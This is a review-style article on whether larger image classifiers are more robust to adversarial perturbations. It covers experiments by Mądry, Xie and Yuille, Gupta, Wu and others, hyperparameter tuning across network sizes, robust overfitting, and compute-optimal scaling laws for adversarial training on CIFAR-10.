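Adversarial training greatly improved the network's resistance to the attack used in training, but left it slightly less resistant to the basic iterative method than standard training did. The clear improvement with size therefore mainly shows that larger networks learn to resist a weak attack more completely.

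Kurakin and colleagues also tried a deeper network with two extra blocks of layers. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the extra blocks raised accuracy against one-step attacks from 73.5% to 75.4% with adversarial training and from 30.8% to 33.5% with standard training. They considered this a less controlled test than changing the width, because the added depth altered much else in the design. Training on iterative attacks did not help, and they wondered whether a benefit would require much larger models.

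### Capacity experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A year later, Mądry and colleagues did get iterative adversarial training to work, on smaller images. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and 64 neurons in a fully connected layer. They doubled all three numbers four times. Most of the weights connect the second convolutional layer to the fully connected one, increasing from about 12,500 in the smallest network to 3.2 million in the largest. They limited perturbations to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), far above the usual limit for colour photographs.

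Under PGD training, the smallest of these networks each learned to give every image the same label. Robust accuracy jumped at the third of the five sizes, which has roughly 200,000 parameters. The largest network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps repeated from 20 random starting points.

On CIFAR-10 they compared only two sizes, a narrow residual network and a version ten times as wide, with roughly a hundred times the parameters:

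| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| On one-step attacks | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues argue that capacity helps because robustness requires a more complicated decision boundary, and their training losses support this. Both networks had enough capacity to fit the clean training images almost perfectly, with an average loss below 0.004 after standard training. After PGD training, the narrow network failed to fit the attacked training images. Its average loss on them was 1.11, compared with 0.0218 for the wide network, which correspond to probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class.

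The wide network's training loss was about fifty times lower, but its robust accuracy on the test set was only 2.1 points higher. It had learned to resist attacks on its training images, and most of that resistance didn't extend to new images. Capacity was evidently no longer the main limit at this width, and more training data might have helped more than further widening.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) used adversarial training on only 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs at each setting, and found that the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as networks became wider or deeper. The gap would widen if larger networks memorised more and generalised less, so the result makes severe overfitting less likely, at least on simple digits. But a small gap doesn't by itself mean high robustness, because a network can do equally badly on both sets.

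An attacker without access to a network can craft adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the first. Mądry and colleagues also found that such examples worked less well as capacity increased, and that the gradients of the two networks became less alike.

### Very deep networks on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille extended the test to residual networks of 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. They trained only on attacked images, using 30 steps of PGD and a limit of 16/255. They then tested the networks with attacks of up to 2,000 steps, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

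| Layers | Clean accuracy | 10 steps of PGD | 2,000 steps of PGD | Ratio of 2,000-step to clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% | 0.69 |
| 338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% | 0.68 |
| 518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% | 0.69 |
| 638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0.69 |

(Their text gives 68.7% for the clean accuracy of the deepest network.)

Robust accuracy rose with each increase in depth, and Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in standard training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. But the adversarially trained networks also gained clean accuracy as they got deeper, and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy hardly changed, so they got more images right under attack mainly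 because they got more images right in general.

Depth also mattered less than some details of training. More than quadrupling the number of layers added 4.5 points. At 152 layers, removing clean images from the training data added 18.3 points, and then a small change to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, added another 3.0. Halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 images added 1.1 points, more than going from 200 to 338 layers did. If two published networks differ in any of these details, comparing them could easily hide or reverse the apparent effect of size.

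These accuracies look somewhat high because the attack aims for one random target class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. This affects networks of every depth, and there is no obvious sign that it favours the deeper ones. The general finding still holds seven years later. *GRAPE* describes model size as often "a key factor" when strong adversarial training is combined with large-scale data augmentation, but notes that extra parameters don't always help.

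### How a failed attack can make size look helpful

The simplest reason an attack can miss an adversarial example is that it takes too few steps. Xie and Yuille trained one 152-layer network on a mixture of clean and attacked images and another on attacked images only. Under 10 steps of PGD, the first network looked more robust, with 56.2% accuracy compared with 52.5% for the second. After 2,000 steps, the first network's accuracy was 20.9% and the second's was 39.2%.

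The attack may also use a poor loss function. In the Inception v3 results above, the standard network scored 25.9% against the basic iterative method but 0.7% against the iterative attack on the least likely class. The two attacks used the same limit, step size and number of steps, and differed only in their objectives. On at least a quarter of the images, the network therefore counted as robust under the first attack even though the second could fool it.

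Very confident predictions are one cause of trouble with the usual loss. Suppose that there are two classes and that the correct one leads by a score of $m$. The loss and its slope are then

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope's magnitude is about 0.000045 at a lead of 10 and about 0.000000002 at a lead of 20. The usual form of PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself. But as the gradients shrink, rounding errors can outweigh them or turn them into zeros, and the attack then moves in a useless direction.

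Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attacker little information. It affected the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had learned filters that act as thresholds on pixel values. When they limited the straight-line length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, PGD failed even at lengths that could confuse a person. An attack that used the network's decisions instead of its gradients then showed that the network was much more brittle than it had appeared under PGD.

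If these failures become more common as networks grow, they can make size appear to improve robustness more than it does. They needn't distort the comparison if they are equally common at every size. For example, a small and a large network might both classify every clean image correctly and have a true robust accuracy of 20%. If the attack misses 5% of the vulnerable images for the small network and 25% for the large one, their measured robust accuracies are 24% and 40%, a 16-point difference due entirely to the attack's failures.

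The CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks are a real example of this. Under a one-step attack, the wide network was 95.1% accurate and the narrow one 90.9%, but PGD reduced both to zero. By contrast, the trend in Xie and Yuille's depth experiment is not an artefact of too few attack steps, because increasing the steps from 10 to 2,000 lowered every network's accuracy by between 10 and 11 points.

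Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, argued that the problem also affects standard training. They widened a seven-layer network and trained it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Wider networks resisted one-step attacks and PGD better. The advantage disappeared against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using the ordinary loss.

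The median gradient also shrank as the networks widened. Sun and colleagues concluded that extra capacity weakens attacks that rely on the gradient of the ordinary loss without providing "real robustness". Their gradient measurements make it plausible that attacks fail more often on larger networks, but they don't rule out a real gain in robustness. A smaller gradient can also mean that the function is flatter around the image, which would make the network harder to fool.

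### Standard training with checked attacks

In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether failed attacks could explain the contradictory results. They trace one side of the dispute, which predates current research on adversarial examples, to a 1993 paper by Fu and Chen claiming that networks with fewer neurons are less sensitive to small changes in the input.

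Gupta and colleagues tested a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10. They varied each network's width across ten sizes, from too small to fit the training data to far larger than necessary, and kept the depth fixed. They used standard training for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version of each network with the best accuracy on a separate validation set. They then attacked 1,000 test images at a range of perturbation limits. With that many images, random sampling alone can shift a measured accuracy by about three points either way.

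The study checked its attacks with Indicators of Attack Failure, a toolkit that tests a running attack for six known kinds of failure, such as uninformative gradients or badly chosen settings. The toolkit detected none of these. The study also used a version of AutoAttack that included PGD with the CW loss as a second check.

Larger networks had lower error rates under attack for all three designs, and AutoAttack gave the same trend as PGD. Gupta and colleagues report that robustness kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had stopped improving, so better clean accuracy can't fully explain the gain. They also estimated how steep the networks were near the test images by sampling 100 noisy copies of each image and taking the largest gradient. This estimate fell as robustness rose for the fully connected and residual networks, but the relationship was weaker for the convolutional design.

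This is the best evidence so far that the advantage of larger networks under standard training is real on these two datasets. However, the checks cover only known kinds of failure, and an untried attack might do more damage to the large networks. Networks of different sizes can also stop at different points in training, because the version with the best validation accuracy is kept.

Von Berg and colleagues found in 2026 that the point at which training stops can matter a good deal. They trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. They trained every network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They measured robustness by the average distance to the decision boundary, as in their theorem. This distance rose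 with width in most of the experiments.

Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception. Among the narrower ones, the distance from the images to the decision boundary fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attributed this to training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed two, and continued training pushes the decision boundary away from the images even after the network classifies them correctly. When all widths trained for seven epochs, the distance rose with width throughout. An experiment that varies size can hold either training accuracy or training time fixed, but usually not both, and here that choice reversed the result for small networks.

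Failed attacks may also have affected their measurements. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded at every size, and most of the failures occurred on the largest networks. Von Berg and colleagues recorded each failure as a distance of 2.0, the longest perturbation they tried, and called this a conservative lower bound. That is correct if no shorter adversarial example exists, but if the attack missed one, the recorded distance is too long and makes large networks look more robust than they are.

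A smaller experiment also suggests that larger networks handle random disturbances better. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks of size 24, 48 and 64 to tell handwritten fours from nines, then blanked out a random 7×7 patch of each image. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, were 0.847, 0.860 and 0.862, so almost all of the gain came from the increase from 24 to 48.

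### Whether better attacks explain the disagreement

The main results under standard training are as follows:

| Study | Data | Result as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet | Ratio of attacked to clean accuracy rises, then falls |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy rises from 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Resistance to PGD rises, resistance to CW doesn't |
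| Borji, 2022 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack rises and then levels off, with exceptions |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2024 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Error under AutoAttack falls |
| von Berg and colleagues, 2026 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Distance to the decision boundary mostly rises |

Better attacks resolve only part of the disagreement. The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 survived AutoAttack, so they are unlikely to be just the result of failed attacks. The finding of Sun and colleagues may come from how the CW attack works. In its standard form, it searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, with no fixed limit on size. It could therefore fool a wide network as often as a narrow one while needing a larger perturbation. The distances measured by von Berg and colleagues fit that explanation, but none of these studies ran both tests on the same networks.

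The decline that Kurakin and colleagues saw in their largest networks is harder to explain by failed attacks, because if attacks fail more often on larger networks, correcting for the failures would make those networks look even worse. Other differences seem more likely causes. They trained only one standard network at each size, so chance may have played a part. They also used the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, which can fall when a larger network correctly classifies additional, more fragile images. ImageNet is also a much harder task than MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a hundred times as many classes. Repeating the Inception experiment with several networks per size and AutoAttack would help separate these possibilities, as would retuning settings such as the regularization weight for each size.

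Even where extra size improves robustness, large networks with standard training remain easy to fool. The CIFAR-10 network with a hundred times the parameters misclassified 96.5% of images under PGD at the usual perturbation limit, while the narrow network with PGD training misclassified 56.3%. Under standard training, extra size mostly helps against perturbations much smaller than those in the usual tests.

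## Reusing training settings from a small network on a large one

Experiments on network size usually keep the training settings fixed as the network grows, even though the best settings can depend on size. Researchers often tune the settings on a small network, where each trial takes less compute, and then train a large network with the same values. If those values suit the small network better, the comparison understates how much the extra parameters can help.

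### A penalty on unstable predictions

Wu and colleagues write adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second, weighted by λ, is a penalty equal to the amount by which an attack can raise that loss. At λ = 1 the two clean losses cancel, which leaves the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A higher λ trains the network to change its predictions less under attack, but usually lowers clean accuracy. TRADES, a widely used method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has the same structure, but its penalty measures how far an attack shifts the predicted class probabilities. That penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it stabilizes wrong predictions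 as well as right ones.

The usual value for TRADES is λ = 6. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tuned λ on ResNet-18 and reused it unchanged on wider networks. Such reuse is still common. *Generalist++* (2025) takes the best settings from one architecture and dataset and applies them to others with little or no further tuning. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) applied one recipe to several other model sizes, where it did better than the usual recipe. Results like these show that borrowed settings work acceptably at other sizes, but comparing sizes requires settings that are about equally good for every network in the comparison.

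### Correct and stable

Wu and colleagues describe robust accuracy as the share of images that are both correctly classified and stable. An image is stable if its predicted label stays the same under every allowed perturbation, even if that label is wrong. Clean accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified, and perturbation stability is the share that are stable.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 70 are stable, meaning an attack cannot change the network's prediction. If 55 images are both correctly classified and stable, robust accuracy is 55%, and the other 15 stable images are misclassified with or without an attack. Now suppose a wider network classifies six of those 15 correctly, but an attack can change its prediction on four of the six. Clean accuracy rises to 86% and robust accuracy to 57%. Perturbation stability falls to 66%, even though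 every image that was robust before is still robust.

### Width at a fixed λ

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at λ = 6. The networks had widening factors of 1, 3, 5 and 10, so the widest had roughly a hundred times the parameters of the narrowest. Clean accuracy rose with width, but perturbation stability fell at every step, and factor 5 had slightly higher robust accuracy than factor 10. These are the averages of three runs against 20 steps of PGD, with the last column calculated from the others:

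| Widening factor | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 21.52% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 13.82% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 13.07% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations, which they explain with their $\sqrt{mH}$ bound on the gradient. The last column suggests a less worrying interpretation, because the whole decline in stability between factors 1 and 10 came from images that the narrow network had got wrong. The share of robust images rose by 6.4 points, while the share of stably wrong images fell by 8.5. Of the images that each network classified correctly, 63% stayed correct under attack at factor 1 and 64% at factor 10.

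The attack may also have inflated the count of stably wrong images. Standard PGD raises the loss on the correct label, which tends to reinforce a wrong answer rather than change it. About 91% of the narrow network's wrong answers counted as stable, a much higher share than of its correct answers.

Factor 5's lead over factor 10 is also weak evidence, because it is only 0.27 points and the results for factor 10 varied by 0.39 between runs. In a further test with four attacks, factor 5 led only under PGD. Factor 10 led by 0.5 to 0.9 points under the other three, which included the Carlini–Wagner attack. At λ = 6, then, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 made little difference.

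Results from the original form of adversarial training support the claim about vulnerability more clearly. At λ = 1, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from 62% at factor 1 to 59% at factor 10.

### Raising λ for wider networks

Wu and colleagues then trained the same networks with six values of λ from 6 to 21. Robust accuracy under PGD was as follows:

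| Widening factor | λ = 6 | λ = 9 | λ = 12 | λ = 18 | Width Adjusted Regularization (final λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 48.01% | 47.87% | 47.02% | 48.06% (9.12) |
| 5 | 54.45% | 55.34% | 55.61% | 55.43% | 55.62% (14.37) |
| 10 | 54.18% | 55.29% | 55.98% | 56.43% | 56.46% (16.43) |

The best λ was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. Raising λ from 6 to 18 lowered the widest network's clean accuracy by 2.7 points but increased its stability from 67.25% to 72.04%. With each network at its own best λ, the widest now beat the factor 5 network by 0.8 points.

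Using a small network's λ for both networks therefore understates the benefit of size, while using a large network's λ for both overstates it. The widest network leads the narrowest by 8.4 points when each uses its best λ, by 6.4 points when both use λ = 6, and by 9.4 points when both use λ = 18.

The bias was larger in the original form of adversarial training. With λ = 1 at both widths, increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold added 2.1 points of robust accuracy, the same gain that Mądry and colleagues reported for a similar pair of networks. With the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points. Even this figure may be too low, because the widest network did best at λ = 2, the highest value tested. The benefit of width in the 2017 experiment may therefore have looked small largely because both networks were trained with the same fixed loss.

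The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the factor-10 network slightly trailed the factor-5 network at λ = 6 but led it by 1.4 points when each used its best λ. In DenseNet, which connects each layer to all later ones within a block, the best λ rose only from 6 to 12 between a narrow version and a much wider one. The best λ also depends on the training method, so no fixed formula converts width into λ. When Wu and colleagues added a technique that perturbs the weights during training, the widest network did best at λ = 12, but only by 0.3 points over λ = 6.

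Their remedy, Width Adjusted Regularization, relies on a quantity that they found to be roughly constant across widths: the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the best λ. They first tune a thin network by hand and record this ratio, ζ. While a wider network trains, they update λ at every step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\!\left(\lambda+0.1\left(\zeta-\frac{L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{penalty}}}\right),\,0\right)$$

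With a widening factor of 0.5, the best λ was 6, and ζ, the ratio of clean loss to penalty, was 30. If the ratio in a wider network is 25, the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, and λ rises by 0.5. If the ratio is 32, λ falls by 0.2. The method's final λ was close to the best λ from the manual search, and it matched that search's robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the widest network scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size, so the gain isn't just due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* instead proposes redesigning the wide network itself.

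### Weight decay and batch size

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, which discourages large weights. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found three different values in use across 21 published methods, and tested them on two widths. The wider network has about four times the parameters of the narrower one. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

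| Training | Weight decay | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| PGD | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.26% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 51.54% | 50.59% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 53.80% | 54.39% |

With PGD training, changing the weight decay moved robust accuracy by almost six points, and doubling the width moved it by at most about one. A WRN-34-20 trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 had robust accuracy three points lower than a WRN-34-10 trained with 0.0005. With TRADES, the ranking of the two networks depended on the weight decay, although the wider one led at both values when batch normalization was treated slightly differently. The differences between widths are small enough that chance could matter. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who watched only that wouldn't notice a bad choice of weight decay.

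A better weight decay can also provide much of the benefit of a higher λ. In a version of the test with a nearly identical perturbation limit, increasing the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised the TRADES score of WRN-34-10 from 51.85% to 54.64%, almost exactly the score of Width Adjusted Regularization. The effects of the two changes may overlap, in which case the best λ at each width would depend on the weight decay.

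Batch size, the number of images behind each update of the weights, produced a clearer reversal. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10 with a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.1. These are the accuracies under 10 steps of PGD:

| Batch size | Learning rate | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 53.58% | 56.60% |
| 512 | 0.1 | 50.69% | 50.17% |
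| 512 | 0.4 | 53.36% | 55.49% |

The larger batch reduced the larger network's accuracy by more than twice as much as ResNet-18's, and the larger network fell behind. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size restored most of its lead. The two networks differ in design as well as size, but the larger network's three-point lead clearly depended on a training setting that many papers mention only in an appendix.

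### Overfitting and when to stop

In adversarial training, a network can lose robustness if training continues too long, whereas longer ordinary training usually helps or at least does no harm. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that robust accuracy on test images peaks, often shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%, while a much smaller ResNet-18, stopped at the right time, reached about 53%. Depending on when its training stops, the larger network can look almost four points better than the ResNet-18 or more than four points worse.

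Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer networks of many widths and found this decline at every width. The lowest robust error reached during training kept falling as the networks widened. At the end of training, however, the error rose and then fell again as width increased, a pattern called double descent. Comparing only fully trained networks could make extra width look harmful over part of the range.

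A number of training epochs that is safe for a small network can also be too many for a large one. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train ResNet-18 and a wide residual network, each on a short schedule and a long one. Only ResNet-18 on the short schedule showed no decline. They attributed this to the early finish combined with the smaller network's limited capacity.

Overfitting doesn't explain the λ results, though. Wu and colleagues saw a larger penalty term in the wide networks on the training data too, from early in training. They also found that the late decline in robust accuracy came mainly from falling stability, while clean accuracy held up.

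With more training data, it matters less when training stops. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that without generated images, robust accuracy peaked before the 90th of 400 epochs. With 20 million generated images, it peaked at the end of training, and longer training helped. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also suggests that data is the limit. It trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for 3,000 epochs, until they robustly fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They still did far worse on the test images. The networks had enough capacity for this training set, though perhaps not for a dataset hundreds of times larger.

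### What to tune at each size

A fair comparison needs a separate choice of λ, weight decay, learning rate and stopping point for each network, with the learning rate matched to the batch size. Choosing the stopping point takes little extra computation, because one training run produces all the candidates. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it, and lost only 0.2 points compared with choosing on the test set. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used a similar method for every size it tested, and larger networks were still more robust. It also found that averaging the weights over recent training steps kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes the exact stopping point less critical. The best learning-rate schedule changed with size. With extra data, a smooth decline beat sudden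 cuts only for networks larger than WRN-28-10.

The other settings need a new training run for every value. Wu and colleagues used 64 GPU hours to train networks of widths 1, 5 and 10 once each, and 384 to try six values of λ at each width. Width Adjusted Regularization takes about 82 GPU hours, including 18 to tune the thin network. A full search over six values of λ, three of weight decay and three of the learning rate would take 54 runs, or 1,728 GPU hours for the widest network alone. That is 72 days on one GPU, without repeating any runs to measure chance variation.

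Some settings can be transferred using less compute. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that the best learning rate changes with width in ordinary training with the usual scaling of weights and updates. It rescales both so that one learning rate can work across many widths. But *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that this works mainly early in training, and that weight decay needs adjusting for it to last. Neither method provides a way to choose λ.

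Tuning also has to target the type of attack used in the comparison. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against adversarial examples made on another network, while raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the network being attacked.

Large studies rarely tune every training setting. Bartoldson and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by dataset size after preliminary trials, but kept the TRADES penalty at 5 and weight decay at 0.0005 for all networks from 6 to 316 million parameters. If wide networks still need a higher penalty when they train on millions of images, the largest networks in the study performed worse than they could have. The λ experiments used only the 50,000 original training images, so they don't show whether that happened.

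## Scaling laws that trade network size against data and compute

Compute can also change along with network size. If two networks train for the same number of steps, they process the same number of images, but the larger one uses more compute because it does more arithmetic on each image. Most of the size experiments so far compared networks this way, which shows what extra parameters add when compute isn't limited. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must instead choose between training a larger network and training a smaller one on more images.

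Researchers study this choice by fitting formulas called scaling laws to many training runs. These formulas predict a network's performance from its size, data and compute. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains that researchers usually assume training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples processed.

### What training costs

For adversarially trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that

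$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images processed. The formula was never off by more than 1% in their runs.

The corresponding factor for ordinary training of language models is 6, because using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and a training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Image networks need more because a convolution reuses its weights at every position. A wide residual network has three stages, which work on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions and hold weights in a ratio of roughly 1:4:16, so the average weight is used at about 146 positions. Adversarial training raises the compute for each step from three forward passes to 27. The ten-step attack takes about 20 of these, the clean prediction that the attack tries to change takes one, and the TRADES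 loss and its gradient take six. Multiplying 2 × 146 × 27 gives about 7,900, close to the measured factor.

### The fitted law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used images from generative models, in datasets of 5 to 100 million. Each network saw almost every image only once. They also varied image quality, mostly by changing the number of steps the generator took. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

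For data of perfect quality, their main formula for the test loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

with $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$ and $\beta=0.23$. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second the loss due to limited data. $E$ would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The loss itself is the TRADES loss.

Lower image quality changes $B$ and $E$. At an FID of 1.65, $B$ becomes about 7.5 and $E$ about 0.56, so the loss would be higher with unlimited images from the best generator than with unlimited perfect images. The formula also predicted results on two datasets with quality levels that were not used to fit it.

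When fitting their formula, Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicted. This removed 12 of the 40 runs used to fit the main constants. Including them hardly changed the constants, but the formula probably overestimates how well very small networks perform when trained on a great deal of data.

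### The best size for a fixed budget

A fixed budget $C$ fixes the product $ND$ at $K=C/7822$. Substituting $D=K/N$ into the law leaves a function of size alone:

$$L(N)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,N^{\beta}}{K^{\beta}}+E.$$

As the network grows, the first term falls and the second rises, because every added parameter reduces the number of images that the budget can cover. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

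$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1}=\beta B N^{\beta-1}K^{-\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N^*=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

With the fitted constants, the last exponent is about 0.49, so the best network size and the best number of images both grow roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, both are about three times as large.

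This balance depends on data quality. A simpler method, which picks the best run at each level of compute, gave an exponent for network size of 0.56 with one of the better image generators and 0.73 with the worst. With images from the worst generator, ten times the compute should go into a network about five times as large and a dataset about twice as large. A developer who can't get good data therefore has more reason to use a large network.

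The previous record holder on CIFAR-10, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images. The law gives the following predictions for this network and some alternatives, using images with an FID of 1.65:

| Parameters | Images processed | Compute | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 100 million | 0.3 | 0.755 | 69.2% |
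| 267 million | 100 million | 1 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 79 million | 338 million | 1 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 1 | 0.739 | 70.3% |

Compute is relative to the previous record. The accuracies come from a linear fit by Bartoldson and colleagues between loss and accuracy under a PGD attack, and they tend to be about one percentage point above AutoAttack accuracy.

In the first two rows, both networks process the same images, and the larger one is better by 1.6 points. When the smaller one gets the same compute as the larger one, it is better by 0.4 points. Both results follow from the same law, in which extra parameters always help if nothing else changes. The same two designs can therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether an experiment fixes the number of steps or the compute. The last row is less reliable because it lies in the region where small networks did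 worse than predicted.

### A smaller network beats the record

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with 79 million parameters and 82 layers, using the same compute budget as the previous record holder. It reached 93.11% accuracy on clean images and 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which was more than three times as large.

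The smaller network also had better data. RobustBench lists 300 million generated images for it and 50 million for the record holder, which had to reuse its images. Some of the smaller network's images were also of slightly higher quality. The smaller network is also deeper and half as wide. According to the scaling law, the better balance of size and data accounts for only about 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gain. However, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of intermediate size at this budget, with images from the same generators, and accuracy rose as the networks became smaller and the datasets larger. This supports the claim that the record holder was too large for its budget, although the exact gain is uncertain.

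Training a network somewhat smaller or larger than the optimum also takes fairly little extra compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute (the published constants give closer to 14%). It needs about 2.3 times as many images, but each takes half as much compute to process. The extra training is worthwhile for a phone or a car, where the network runs many times after a single training run.

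The compute needed to match the optimal network's performance rises steeply as networks get smaller. According to the scaling law, a network a quarter of the optimal size needs about twice the compute. At about a twentieth of the optimal size, the size term alone equals the optimal network's entire reducible loss, so no amount of data can make up the difference. For the previous record's compute budget, that limit is about five million parameters. The true minimum is probably higher, given how the smallest networks performed. The limit applies to reaching one level of performance with one training method, not to what a five-million-parameter network could represent.

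### Where the curve levels off

The largest run used a 94-layer network with 366 million parameters, which processed 500 million images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It used about seven times as much compute as the 79-million-parameter network and scored 2.1 points higher. The scaling law predicts a gain of about 2.5 points, so it was reasonably accurate even at nearly six times the compute of the largest run in the main fit.

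Further gains take more and more compute. With the best balance of network size and data, ten times the compute removes about 24% of the reducible loss. Starting from the compute used for the previous record, the first tenfold increase adds about three points of accuracy and the second adds a little over two. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current data-centre chips, even with unlimited perfect data.

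Under the scaling law, loss with perfect images levels off at 0.48, equivalent to about 90% accuracy. With images from the best generator, the limit is about 84%. A second formula, which models the effect of data quality differently, gives a final loss of 0.52 for perfect data, equivalent to about 87%, so the choice of formula changes the limit by about three points.

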